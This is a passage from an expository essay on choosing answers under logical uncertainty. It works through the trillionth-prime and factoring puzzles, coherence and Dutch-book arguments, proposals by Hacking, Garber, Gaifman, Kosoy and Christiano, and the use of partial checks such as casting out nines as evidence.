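# Choosing an answer before it can be verified: decisions under logical uncertainty

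## When an answer is due before it can be checked

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things already known. Someone who understands every line of a computer program may still not know what it will output, because running it would take longer than they have. They lack the time to work out the consequences of what they know, rather than any fact about the outside world. The subject belongs to decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose between options, and to agent foundations, a field that tries to describe reasoning agents mathematically. In both fields, an agent is any person or machine that makes choices.

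Real agents have deadlines, so they often have to act on a candidate answer to a mathematical question before they have verified it. An agent with unlimited time could settle every such question first. A candidate answer is one an agent could give now, proved or not, and verifying it means finding a proof or completing a computation that settles whether it is correct.

### Two ten-second puzzles

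*Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes a robot that has ten seconds to pick a digit and gets a cookie if the trillionth prime number ends in that digit. The robot can't calculate the answer in that time. It gets nothing if it doesn't answer, so any guess that might be right is better than no guess.

Six of the ten possible last digits can be ruled out quickly. A large number that ends in 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8 is divisible by 2, and one that ends in 5 is divisible by 5, so a large prime can end only in 1, 3, 7 or 9. A commenter under *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* pointed out that, by a theorem, large primes end in each of these digits about equally often. A guess among the four therefore has about a one in four chance of being right, compared with one in ten for a guess among all ten digits. Another commenter considered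 improving the guess by estimating the prime's size, but saw no option between a minutely better guess and the full answer.

*The Nth Prime Page* (Booker) gives the trillionth prime as 29,996,224,275,833, so the digit is 3. Booker's server uses programs and data sets that he supplied in advance and can take up to ten seconds to return a result, so a robot with access to it might just meet the deadline. Whether a question is too hard to check in time depends on the agent's program and machine.

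To verify that a given prime is the trillionth, an agent has to determine how many primes there are up to it. The Arch Linux documentation for *primecount*, a prime-counting program, gives the default method's running time for counting the primes up to x as proportional to x^(2/3) / log² x. For the trillionth prime this is about a million, omitting a constant factor, so the program need not visit a trillion primes one by one. But an agent that cannot finish the count in time gains little from being told "3", because confirming the digit takes much the same work as finding it.

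In *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz offers the reader £100 for the prime factors of 82,717, again with ten seconds to answer. The reader only has to say "181 and 457". Someone who tries the primes in order, starting with 2, reaches 181 on the forty-second attempt, which is too slow for most people. A reader who was told the answer could check most of it almost at once, since checking takes one multiplication and a few small divisions to confirm that both numbers are prime.

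Factoring 82,717 is hard, but checking a proposed pair of factors is easy. The agent mainly needs a good search method, and if the search succeeds in time, no uncertainty remains. The trillionth prime is hard to check as well as to find, so when time runs out, a good candidate looks much like a bad one. Factoring poses the same kind of problem if the search fails, because the agent must then name an untested pair or say nothing.

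For some questions no check exists. Suppose someone asks whether a certain program will ever stop. If it does, running it for long enough will show this. If it runs for ever, no finite run will show that, and there may be no proof of it either. For any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic, some programs run for ever although no proof from those axioms shows it. A bet on such a program might never be settled. The robot's situation is better, because whoever holds the cookie can do the calculation later and decide whether to hand it over. Most of the problems that decision theorists use to study logical uncertainty resemble the robot's in that a definite answer exists and someone could eventually compute it, but the agent has to commit first.

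### Uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about consequences

Logical uncertainty is usually contrasted with empirical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about how the world is. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which algorithm the computer runs but is unsure of the output. Perhaps the input depends on a coin toss that the observer did not see, in which case the observer has to look at the coin. Or perhaps the program works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has never calculated that digit. In that case the observer can become certain of the output by thinking alone.

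Most practical situations involve both empirical and logical uncertainty. A poker player does not know which cards the opponent holds (empirical uncertainty) and may not have worked out which hands those cards could make (logical uncertainty). Logical uncertainty can also exist without empirical uncertainty. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an agent who is certain of a mathematical description that picks out exactly one universe as her own, but is still unsure of most of what that description implies.

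Probabilities can also describe logical uncertainty, even though the answer is fixed rather than random. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) observes that most people, if asked for the 10^100th decimal digit of pi, would give each of the ten possibilities about one chance in ten. They would do so without a proof that the digits of pi occur equally often in the long run, which is still an open problem. Mathematicians often make such estimates. Yuan notes that 1/ln N is a reasonable guess at the chance that a large number N is prime before trying any divisions. For numbers near the trillionth prime, that is about 1 in 31.

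### Credence and expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that the option will lead to it:

EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | a) × U(o)

Here a is the option, the sum is over the outcomes o, and Cr(o | a) is the credence in o given that the agent takes a. The standard rule is to take an option with the highest expected utility.

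Let a cookie have utility 1 and no cookie utility 0. If the robot has a credence of 1/4 in each of the digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, the expected utility of answering "7" is 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 0.25. The same goes for "1", "3" and "9". Answering "4" or staying silent has an expected utility of 0, so the robot should name any one of the four digits.

This calculation treats the true answer and three impossible ones alike. There is no possible world in which the trillionth prime ends in 7, so it is not obvious what utility such a world would have. *Logical uncertainty, kind of. A proposal, at least* proposes attaching utilities only to cookies. Someone who wins a cookie by calling a coin toss correctly does not value heads for its own sake. Similarly, the robot needs only a credence that saying "7" will get it the cookie, and does not have to imagine life under a different arithmetic. That seems right,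 but it does not explain where the credence of 1/4 comes from.

The number for primes has unusually good support because it rests on a theorem. The commenter who cited the theorem also warned against generalising from it, and gave smooth structures on n-dimensional space as a case where past results would mislead. These are, roughly, the essentially different ways of doing calculus on the space. There is exactly one for every n except 4, and for n = 4 there are uncountably many. If an agent had settled every other dimension and ran out of time on the fourth, all its results would suggest the answer "one", which is wrong. A theory of guessing for mathematics in general therefore cannot assume that unproved facts behave like random draws.

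### Why the standard advice is to do the calculation

Decision theorists normally require credences to obey the laws of probability. Schwarz sets one consequence of these laws as an exercise. Suppose that C follows logically from A and B together, and that an agent has a credence above 0.99 in each of A and B. C can be false only if A or B is false. The agent's credence that A is false is below 0.01, and likewise for B, so its credence in C must be above 0.98, even if it hasn't noticed that C follows from A and B. If it is certain of A and B, it must also be certain of C.

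The answer "181 and 457" follows from simple facts of arithmetic that any reader is highly confident about. By the laws of probability, the reader should have been confident of the answer as soon as the offer was made, but hardly anyone is.

Logical omniscience is the strong assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. In chess, Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that either one side can force a win or both can force a draw. Schwarz remarks that if two ideal agents cared only about winning, one would therefore resign before the first move or they would agree to a draw. A faster computer would not make a real agent logically omniscient, because the tree of logical implications, as *Embedded Agency* describes it, outgrows any container.

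An omniscient agent also has no reason to think. Schwarz compares turning left, turning right, and calculating which way is better before turning. If calculating takes any time or effort, turning the better way immediately is better than calculating first, and an omniscient agent already knows which way that is. But only further thought could raise the robot's chances above one in four. The theory leaves out the robot's main question, which is what to do with its ten seconds.

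In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider an agent choosing between two options. One pays the value of the 10^100th binary digit of pi, which is 1 or 0. The other pays 0.6 for certain. Under Bayesian decision theory, the standard theory of choice by credences and utilities, the only recommendation is to calculate the digit, then take the first option if it is 1 and the second if it is 0. This gives a realistic agent no usable guidance, because even a method that took just one step per digit would need 10^100 steps.

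Most people would take the 0.6, and Oesterheld and colleagues consider this rational if the agent cannot predict the digit better than chance. With a credence of 1/2 that the digit is 1, the uncertain option has an expected utility of 0.5, and it would be worth taking only if that credence were above 0.6. The condition may not hold, because as far as Oesterheld and colleagues know, nobody has established whether the nth digit of pi can be guessed better than at random in fewer than about n steps.

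Over a long series of such choices in which the digit is 1 half the time, an omniscient agent would collect 1 in those cases and 0.6 in the rest, for an average of 0.8. An agent that always takes the sure payment averages 0.6. Omniscience would therefore be worth 0.2 per choice here, and no choice available to the bounded agent can recover that difference. A useful theory has to explain why taking 0.6 is reasonable even when the digit turns out to be 1.

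Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. In 1967 the statistician Leonard Savage, whose work helped found the standard theory, described a person who has to bet on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, even if the computation cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking, or would that entail paradox?" The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question in his own paper and stressed that the problem is entirely general, not specific to pi. Nearly half a century later, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wrote that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty and that there was still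 no satisfactory theory of it. The abstract of their paper appears in MIRI's *New report* (2015).

### The parts of the problem

An agent in the robot's position first needs to score its candidates, using credences that it can work out before the deadline and that don't depend on proofs it lacks. It then has to choose based on those scores, taking account of any unfinished check. It also has to decide when to stop checking and answer, since a few more seconds of checking might secure the cookie or lose it.

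A single guess reveals little about the method that produced it, but an agent that faces many similar questions can learn which methods work well. Oesterheld and colleagues base their theory on such sequences of choices and require only that the agent come to prefer the 0.6 over time. They argue that no theory could tell an agent the best way to use ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, or what odds to accept tomorrow on an unproved conjecture.

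In some problems, the value of an answer also depends on which answer the agent gives. For example, one option may have value only if the agent's own program picks the other. An agent that reasons about its own choice may then undermine that reasoning. Finally, if the digit was 1, the agent that took 0.6 could have had more, and it would have known this with enough further thought. Whether it still chose correctly depends on what "correct" means for an agent that could always have kept thinking.

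## Why the rules of probability do not rank unproved answers

The robot that has ten seconds to name a digit needs a score for each candidate, and the obvious choice is a credence that obeys the laws of probability. When a question has a provable answer, these laws require a credence of 1 in that answer and 0 in every other, so the robot could find the right credences only by answering the question.

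### Coherent credences already contain the answer

A set of credences is coherent if it agrees with the laws of probability. Suppose that A implies B. Then A is never true without B, and the probability of B splits into two parts:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A)

If A implies B, then P(B) is the sum of P(A) and P(B and not A). Neither part can be negative, so P(A) cannot exceed P(B). Now let A be the axioms of arithmetic, which the robot accepts with certainty, so P(A) = 1. Every statement that follows from the axioms must then also have a probability of 1. If the axioms refute a statement, its negation has a probability of 1, so the statement itself has a probability of 0.

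"The trillionth prime ends in 3" follows from the axioms, since counting the primes up to that point would prove it. Coherent credences therefore give 3 a probability of 1 and each of the other nine digits a probability of 0. This means 7 ties with 4, although 7 is the better guess for anyone who has not done the count.

No program can compute coherent credences for every statement of arithmetic. Such a program would give values near 1 to the provable statements and near 0 to the refutable ones, so anyone could use it to tell the two apart. Logicians have proved that no program can do this if the axioms are consistent. Coherence allows intermediate credences in statements that are neither provable nor refutable, but each of the robot's ten candidates is one or the other.

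### Dutch books

The best-known argument for coherence concerns betting and comes from the statistician Bruno de Finetti. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, present it as a game. A bookie announces a price p for a bet on each statement. A gambler then picks some of the bets and chooses a stake α for each. The bookie receives

α × (X − p)

where X is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false, and the gambler receives the opposite amount. If α is positive, the bookie is buying a ticket that pays out if the statement is true. If α is negative, the bookie is selling one.

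A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses the bookie money whatever happens. Suppose that A implies B, but the bookie prices a £1 ticket on A at 60p and one on B at 50p. The gambler sells the bookie a ticket on A and buys one on B. If A and B are both true, the two payouts cancel, and if both are false, neither ticket pays. Either way, the bookie loses 10p. If only B is true, the bookie loses £1.10. De Finetti proved that a bookie's prices are safe from every Dutch book exactly when they are coherent.

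Now suppose the robot is the bookie and sells tickets on 1, 3, 7 and 9 at 25p each. The prices add up to £1 and look sensible, but a gambler who has counted the primes can buy the ticket on 3. The robot will then lose 75p in every possible world, because arithmetic does not vary between worlds. The only safe prices are £1 for 3 and nothing for any other digit, so the robot has to be logically omniscient to avoid every Dutch book.

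The robot's loss less clearly reveals a fault in its reasoning. A gambler who had secretly seen a coin land could also take money from anyone who priced heads at 50p, and few people would call the victim irrational. The coin could have landed the other way, whereas the prime could not have ended in 7, but in both cases the gambler wins by knowing something the victim does not. A gambler as ignorant as the robot would not know which ticket to buy. But a bookie who knew that A implies B and still charged more for A could have found the losing combination unaided. Under a good repair of the theory, this bookie's prices would be irrational and the robot's would not.

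### Loosening the requirement

I. J. Good allowed probabilities to change through thought alone, and called such probabilities "evolving" and later "dynamic". He applied them to chess. A player who studies a position gets no new information, since the board and the rules were known from the start, but may still become much more confident that a sacrifice wins. On this view the robot may hold a credence of 1/4 now and 1 after a full count. The agent must still judge what the value should be at each moment, so Good's idea allows a sensible ranking but does not determine one.

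Seidenfeld and colleagues also try out another of Good's ideas, the "statistician's stooge", an assistant who knows more than the statistician and withholds part of it. Their example uses a square whose corners lie on a circle. A random point in the circle falls in the square with probability 2/π. A statistician who knows π only to 3.14159 cannot work out this probability beyond 0.6366. The stooge draws random points and reports how many land in a certain region, without saying that the region is the square. The statistician can then treat the hit rate as an ordinary unknown quantity and hold coherent credences about it.

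In the example, the stooge draws 10^16 points, and a fraction 0.63661977236 of them land in the region. The statistician becomes more than 99.9% confident that the true rate lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The stooge, who knows that the rate is 2/π, can infer that the sixth decimal digit of π is 2. The method works only because the stooge hides the fact that makes the problem mathematical. Seidenfeld and colleagues object that the statistician has no general recipe for choosing the substitute quantity. The method would also need 10^16 draws to find one digit.

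Hacking (2012), in *Slightly more realistic personal probability*, first published in 1967, repairs the betting argument so that it distinguishes the robot from the careless bookie. His version considers only worlds that are "personally possible" for the agent, meaning that the agent has not yet ruled them out by observation or reasoning. A set of bets shows a fault only if it loses in all of these worlds. The robot has not ruled out a world in which the trillionth prime ends in 7, and in that world the ticket on 3 pays nothing. The robot's 25p prices are therefore acceptable.

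An implication constrains an agent's credences once the agent has recognised it. Someone who has not connected the statements "181 divides 82,717" and "82,717 is not prime" may give the first a credence of 0.3 and the second 0.2. Once this person notices that a number with such a divisor can't be prime, the second credence must be at least as high as the first. Each implication the agent newly recognises rules out some worlds and narrows the range of acceptable credences.

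The drawback of Hacking's rule is that an agent that has recognised very little may rank its answers in almost any way. It could even give a credence of 0.9 to both a statement and its negation, if the negation is worded differently and the agent has not noticed the relation. Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what this view leaves of the old distinction between coherent and incoherent. Part of it survives, because an agent can fail to adjust its credences after recognising an implication. But the rule only excludes rankings, and it excludes too few for the robot to settle on a guess.

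Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) approached the problem from the philosophy of science. Astronomers had known for decades about a small shift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory did not explain. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity entails the shift, and this counted as strong support for his theory. Standard probability theory has trouble explaining why, because if an agent is already certain of the evidence E, then P(H | E) = P(H) for any hypothesis H, so E cannot raise the agent's credence in H.

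Garber answers that scientists learned a logical fact, "H entails E", which can have its own credence. Suppose an agent divides its credence as follows: 0.2 that H is true and entails E, 0.1 that H is true and does not entail E, 0.2 that H is false and entails E, and 0.5 that H is false and does not entail E. Its credence in H is 0.3. If it learns that H entails E, only the two cases with 0.2 remain, so its credence in H rises to 0.5.

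Garber's agent must still respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", but it may treat statements with a richer internal structure as single units. The robot could then give any credence to "the trillionth prime ends in 3". It could even give 0.97 credence to its ending in 4, unless it had separately established that no large prime ends in 4. A real agent can't always follow even the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Testing directly whether a formula with 50 basic statements is always true means checking 2^50 combinations of true and false, about 10^15.

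Howson, in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, argues that solutions of this kind have serious internal difficulties and couldn't solve the problem of old evidence anyway. He thinks classical Bayesian theory can handle that problem in a straightforward way. Even if he is right about old evidence, the robot still needs credences in arithmetical statements, and a classical treatment would give it only credences of 1 or 0.

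Haim Gaifman (2004) requires coherence only over a limited stock of sentences. The agent doesn't have to respect an implication unless it can derive it using only sentences in the stock. Suppose the robot's stock contains its ten candidates, the fact that exactly one of them is right, and the rules for divisibility by 2 and 5. The robot can then derive that 0, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 are wrong, so it must give each of them a credence of 0, and its credences in 1, 3, 7 and 9 must add up to 1. The count that singles out 3 is outside the stock, so it doesn't constrain the robot's credences.

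This gives the robot part of the ranking it needs, since 7 can no longer rank below 4. But the robot may still divide its credence among 1, 3, 7 and 9 in any way. A larger stock would narrow the choice, but one large enough to contain the full count would bring back the original problem.

Seidenfeld and colleagues object that even the weakened rules of Garber and Gaifman are too strict, because a real person's reasoning need not follow any of them. They add that none of these proposals, including Hacking's, has a decision theory for how the agent should use its modified probabilities. In the robot's cookie example, the standard rule of expected utility may be enough if something first determines the credences.

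### Measuring incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues propose a way to measure how incoherent an agent is. Rounding coherent probabilities to ten decimal places can make them incoherent, and so can rounding them to two, but the two errors are not equally bad. Their measure is the loss that a gambler can be sure of inflicting on the agent, divided by an "escrow", a sum that reflects the size of the bets. Without the division, a gambler could make any incoherence look worse by raising the stakes.

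In one version, the escrow for a bet is the size of its stake, so the degree of incoherence of a single price P for a mathematical constant c is |c − P|. If the robot prices 3 at 0.25, its degree of incoherence on that statement is 0.75, because the statement is true and c is 1. If it prices 7 at 0.25, the degree is 0.25, because that statement is false and c is 0.

The measure can also help somewhat when an agent is already incoherent. Suppose the robot gives a credence of 0.2 to "3", 0.2 to "7" and 0.4 to "some other digit", which add up to 0.8 instead of 1. A gambler asks for the price of a bet on 3 against 7, with all money returned if the digit is neither. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that the ordinary formula for conditional probability, 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5, gives a price that does not increase the robot's guaranteed rate of loss. They also show that, under certain conditions,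 an agent can start from incoherent credences, update them by the usual rule on repeated random samples, and still converge on the truth. In the example of the circle and the square, such an agent's estimate approaches 2/π.

None of this tells the robot whether to prefer 3 to 7. To calculate |c − P| for a digit, it would have to know c, which is what it is trying to guess. Nor can it simply minimise the incoherence it expects. With a credence of 1/4 that 3 is right, the expected degree of incoherence of a price P is

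1/4 × (1 − P) + 3/4 × P = 1/4 + P/2

and this is lowest when P is 0. The same holds for 1, 7 and 9, so the robot would end up pricing every digit at nothing.

### The robot's credences, one theorem at a time

The LessWrong post that introduced the robot does propose definite probabilities. It describes a reasoner that can do any probability calculation but has a limited pool of proved theorems. The reasoner treats each unproved statement as a string of symbols that may be true or false, and discards any combination of truth values that conflicts with a theorem in the pool. It then gives the remaining combinations equal probability. This applies the principle of maximum entropy, under which an agent should spread its credence as evenly as its knowledge allows.

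The robot begins with ten statements, one for each digit. Each may be true or false, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations. As the robot proves more, fewer combinations remain.

| What the robot has proved so far | Combinations left | Credence in each digit still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,024 | 1/2 |
| At least one digit is right | 1,023 | 512/1,023 |
| No two digits are right | 10 | 1/10 |
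| The digit is odd | 5 | 1/5 |
| The digit is not 5 | 4 | 1/4 |

The robot can stop at any row and name one of the digits with the highest credence, so it has some chance of a cookie even after a few milliseconds. If it had time to prove that the digit is 3, only one combination would remain. Unlike the repairs of Hacking, Garber and Gaifman, this procedure specifies how to divide credence among 1, 3, 7 and 9.

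The method can be slow, because each added statement doubles the number of combinations. Twenty statements give about a million, which is comparable to the number of steps in a full count of the primes, ignoring constant factors. In the post, the robot reduces the work by tracking only statements with a proved connection to the question, directly or through other statements.

Proving another theorem can also make the ranking worse. Suppose the robot has reached the last row of the table and considers the statement R, "the trillionth prime leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5". It has not proved anything about R, so each of the four possible digits can occur with R true or R false, which gives eight combinations. The robot then proves that if the prime ends in 3, R is true. This rules out the combination of the digit 3 with R false. Of the seven combinations left, one has the digit 3,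 while the digits 1, 7 and 9 have two each. The credence in 3 falls from 1/4 to 1/7, and the credence in each of the other digits rises to 2/7.

The robot has learned something true and trivial, and the digits it now considers most probable are all wrong. If it then proves that R is false when the prime ends in 1, 7 or 9, four combinations remain and each digit's probability returns to 1/4. But if the deadline comes before it finishes these proofs, the robot is certain to lose the cookie.

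A commenter found the same defect in the treatment of general laws. Let U be the statement that every number has some property, which implies that 0 has it, 1 has it, and so on. If the robot has derived k such consequences but proved none of them, U is true in one combination of truth values and false in 2^k, so its credence is 1/(1 + 2^k). With ten consequences this is 1/1,025, and proving all ten would raise it only to 1/2. Deriving a consequence is usually easier than proving it, so the credence in U tends towards 0 as the robot thinks for longer, even if every instance of U is provable.

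### Reference classes and selected facts

The figure of 1/4 also depends on which other numbers the robot compares with the trillionth prime. If the robot treats it as a typical large prime, each of the four digits is equally likely. But the robot could instead compare it with primes in similar positions. The primes in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on up to 100 billion end in 9, 1, 9, 9, 9, 3, 3, 3, 9, 3 and 7. Based on those cases, the robot would give 9 a credence of 5/11, 3 a credence of 4/11, and 1 and 7 a credence of 1/11 each, so it would answer "9" and lose. Eleven cases are too few to outweigh a theorem about all large primes, but maximum entropy does not provide this judgement about evidence, so the robot's designer has to supply it.

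Commenters under the post disagreed about how much the example proves. One, who had warned against generalising from primes, also mentioned the last digit of the number of different finite groups of a given size (a group is a set with a rule for combining its members). He believed that these digits follow no stable distribution and vary unpredictably, so no theorem would support giving each digit equal probability.

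Another commenter pointed out that different shortcuts favour different last digits. Suppose, unrealistically, that an estimate places the trillionth prime among the twenty numbers from 29,996,224,275,821 to 29,996,224,275,840. Six of these are not divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Two of the six end in 3 and two in 9, so 3 and 9 each have a credence of 1/3. If a different estimate moves the range up by three, there are five candidates. Two end in 9 and one each in 1, 3 and 7, so 9 alone has the highest credence. Both ranges contain the true prime. The first commenter replied that real estimates would be off by millions, so the four digits would be almost equally likely. He was surely right about primes, but on a less regular question the choice of shortcut could determine which answer is chosen. The second commenter suggested averaging over the available approximations.

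The second commenter also worried about a malicious third party who knows the answer and wants to deprive the robot of its cookie. In the limited-deduction scheme, this person could do so without lying. Suppose they prove to the robot that three separate statements follow if the prime ends in 3, and say nothing about the other digits. If the robot has no other information about these statements, the digit 3 allows only one combination of truth values for them, while 1, 7 and 9 each allow eight. The robot's credence in 3 drops to 1/25, against 8/25 for each of the other digits. Checking the proofs would not protect the robot, since they are all correct, so it would have to consider why it was given these facts and no others.

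### Scores that no fast program can beat

Later researchers looked for scores that were better justified than equal shares. Garrabrant and colleagues designed logical inductors, procedures that assign credences to unproved statements in such a way that no efficiently computable betting strategy can exploit them without limit. This guarantee leaves an inductor's early credences almost unconstrained, so it doesn't determine how the robot should score its ten digits. Two other approaches bear more directly on the robot's problem.

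Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, evaluate a scoring program over a whole family of questions. A single question is a poor test, because a program that just prints "3" is perfect on the trillionth prime, although its author had to know the digit. Kosoy and Appel therefore start from a probability distribution over questions x, each with a true value f(x), such as 1 for yes and 0 for no. They consider programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Such a program P is optimal if, for every rival Q of the same kind,

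E[(P(x) − f(x))²] ≤ E[(Q(x) − f(x))²] + ε

Here E is the average over the distribution, and ε is an allowance that shrinks as the questions get longer.

For the robot, the family could be "does the nth prime end in 3?", with n drawn at random from the numbers of a given length. Known methods of counting primes are far too slow to qualify, because their running time grows roughly as a power of n rather than of the number of digits in n. A program that always replies 1/4 has an average squared error of 3/16, or about 0.19. Always replying 1/10 gives 0.21, and always replying 1/2 gives 0.25. If no fast program can detect a pattern in these digits, 1/4 is the optimal reply. A robot with a credence of 1/4 minimizes its expected squared error by reporting 1/4, which would not be true of the absolute difference |c − P|.

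Kosoy and Appel show that optimal estimators resemble ordinary probabilities in many ways. For example, adding optimal estimators for two quantities gives an optimal estimator for their sum. This agreement with the laws of probability does not require omniscience because it is approximate and holds on average over the family.

Such estimators could also score statements in a formal theory. A program can quickly check whether a given text is a valid proof, even when finding one is hard. Let a be the estimated probability that a statement has a proof of at most k symbols, and b the same for its negation. The statement's score is a / (a + b). If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the score is 0.75. As k increases, longer proofs count, and a provable statement's score should approach 1.

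This is a clearer standard than maximum entropy because it defines what a better score would be. But we still have to choose a reference class, now in the form of a distribution over questions. A program that is optimal on average can also be badly wrong on the one question the robot faces. Knowing that an optimal estimator exists does not give the robot a practical way to find one before its deadline.

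### Estimates that respond to arguments

Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence*, start from the way mathematicians make informed guesses. Without evidence that two quantities are related, people often treat them as unrelated and estimate the average of their product as the product of their averages:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y]

People revise an estimate if someone points out a connection. Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, are an example. Near the trillionth prime, about 1 number in 31 is prime. If whether N is prime were unrelated to whether N + 2 is prime, both would be prime in about 1 in 31² = 961 cases.

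But N and N + 2 are related. N + 2 is odd whenever N is, so the chance that neither is divisible by 2 is twice what the first estimate assumed. Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate. The chance that neither of two unrelated numbers is divisible by 3 is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, but for N and N + 2 it is only 1/3, so the estimate must be multiplied by 3/4. Together these corrections raise the estimate from 1 in 961 to about 1 in 641. Further corrections for 5, 7 and the larger primes bring it to about 1 in 728. Each step has a definite reason, though none proves that a particular pair is prime or that there are infinitely many twin primes.

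Christiano, Neyman and Xu use the term "heuristic estimator" for a procedure that would do this in general. It takes a mathematical quantity Y and a list of arguments π, and returns an estimate G(Y | π). Like a proof checker, it can use arguments supplied by someone else, but an argument may shift the estimate without settling the question. They list properties a good estimator should have and report that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open problem is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments and reject the spurious ones.

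For the robot, such an estimator might start with 1/10 for each digit and move to 1/4 for each remaining digit when it receives the arguments about 2 and 5. A trivial consequence of "ends in 3" should not change the estimate, because it gives no reason to think that 3 is less likely than 7. That would fix the worst fault of the limited-deduction scheme. But a hostile person could still mislead the estimator by presenting every valid argument for 9 and omitting those against it.

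Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, add the principle that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. In the simplest version,

G(Y − G(Y | π) | π) = 0

If the arguments already available to an estimator show that its estimate is too low, the estimate should have been higher. They also consider requiring the average error over a distribution of problems to be zero, which is easier to test and closer to Kosoy and Appel's standard, but they find obstacles to meeting this requirement in two estimation problems.

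Neyman's *A Computational No-Coincidence Principle* (2025) is about when to trust a default estimate. The paper uses reversible circuits, which turn each string of 3n bits into another string of 3n bits and never give two inputs the same output. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs behaved like random strings, about 1 in 2^n of these inputs would give an output that also ends in n zeros. That makes about 2^n such inputs, or 1,024 for n = 10. A circuit with no such inputs would be an enormous coincidence unless something in its structure explained their absence.

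The conjecture is that there is a fast checking program that accepts some short explanation for every circuit with this property, and accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits. If this is true, every extreme departure from the default estimate has a short explanation that a fast program could check. An agent would still have to find the explanation before its deadline, and the conjecture does not imply that the search would be quick.

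## Using an unfinished check as evidence

An agent that can't finish a check before the deadline may still be able to do part of it. If most wrong answers would fail that part, the agent should give more credence to an answer that passes. How much more depends on the share of wrong answers that would also pass.

### Two quick tests for a pair of factors

Suppose a friend keeps proposing pairs of three-digit primes as the factors of 82,717, and about one pair in a hundred is right. The agent has no time to multiply the numbers. It starts with a credence of 0.01 in each new pair.

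One quick test is to check only the last digits, since the product has to end in 7. Three-digit primes end in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so a pair has 16 possible combinations of last digits. Four of these give a product ending in 7 (1 and 7, 3 and 9, and the same two in reverse), so about 1 in 4 wrong pairs passes the test.

Another is casting out nines, an old way of catching mistakes in arithmetic. The agent adds up the digits of a number, then the digits of the result, until a single digit remains. This works because a number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder when divided by 9. Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, explains the idea for division by 3, using a two-digit number with digits a and b:

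10a + b = 9a + (a + b)

Since 9a is divisible by 3, the number leaves the same remainder as a + b when divided by 3. The same is true for division by 9, since 9a is also divisible by 9. The argument extends to longer numbers because 100, 1,000 and so on are each one more than a multiple of 9.

The digits of 82,717 add up to 25, and 2 + 5 = 7. The correct factors, 181 and 457, reduce to 1 and 7 in the same way, and 1 × 7 = 7, so the pair passes the check. A prime above 3, or a product of two such primes, can leave any of six remainders when divided by 9, so about 1 in 6 wrong pairs also passes.

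The right pair is certain to pass both tests. If the tests are independent, a wrong pair passes both with probability 1/4 × 1/6 = 1/24. By Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising credences on new evidence, the odds that the pair is right are multiplied by 24:

1/99 × 24 = 24/99

This is a credence of 24/123, or about 0.20. Of a hundred proposals, the one right pair survives along with about four of the 99 wrong ones.

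The pair 179 and 443 is one of the wrong pairs that pass both tests. Its last digits multiply to 27, which ends in 7, as 82,717 does. Its digit sums reduce to 8 and 2, whose product, 16, reduces to 7, as the digit sum of 82,717 does. But 179 × 443 = 79,297, which is 3,420 too small. The product of a pair that passes both tests may differ from 82,717 by any multiple of 90.

Comparing remainders on division by 11 would have shown that this pair is wrong. About 1 in 10 wrong pairs passes that test, so the credence that a pair is correct after passing all three tests would be about 0.71. A pair that fails any of them is certainly wrong.

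These figures are correct only if each test catches errors the others miss. Suppose the agent follows casting out nines with the same test for threes. About half of all wrong pairs pass the test for threes, so the agent might double the odds again and raise its credence from 0.20 to 0.33. That would be a mistake, because every pair that passes the test for nines also passes the test for threes.

The figures also depend on how the friend chooses the pairs. If the friend knows the tests and proposes only pairs that pass them, passing is no evidence, and the credence should stay at 0.01.

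Schwarz remarks that his ten-year-old daughter already knew every fact in his explanation of the rule for 3, and that he only helped her put them together. He also doubts that credences in impossible situations help to describe such cases. When he overlooks a checkmate, for example, it is hard to describe a situation in which his move is safe. The quick tests partly avoid this difficulty, because 1/24 is a share of pairs that really are wrong.

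### Searching for a counterexample

Horvitz and Klein (1995), in *Reasoning, Metareasoning, and Mathematical Truth*, applied the same reasoning to an automated theorem prover, a program that works out whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. They wanted to formalise how mathematicians become confident of a theorem before it is proved. Many were confident of Fermat's last theorem, for example, partly because of inductive evidence.

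Their program used the matrix method, which looks for a way to make the premises true and the conclusion false. It first rewrites the premises and the negation of the conclusion as a list of clauses. A clause is a set of literals joined by "or", and a literal is a basic statement or its negation.

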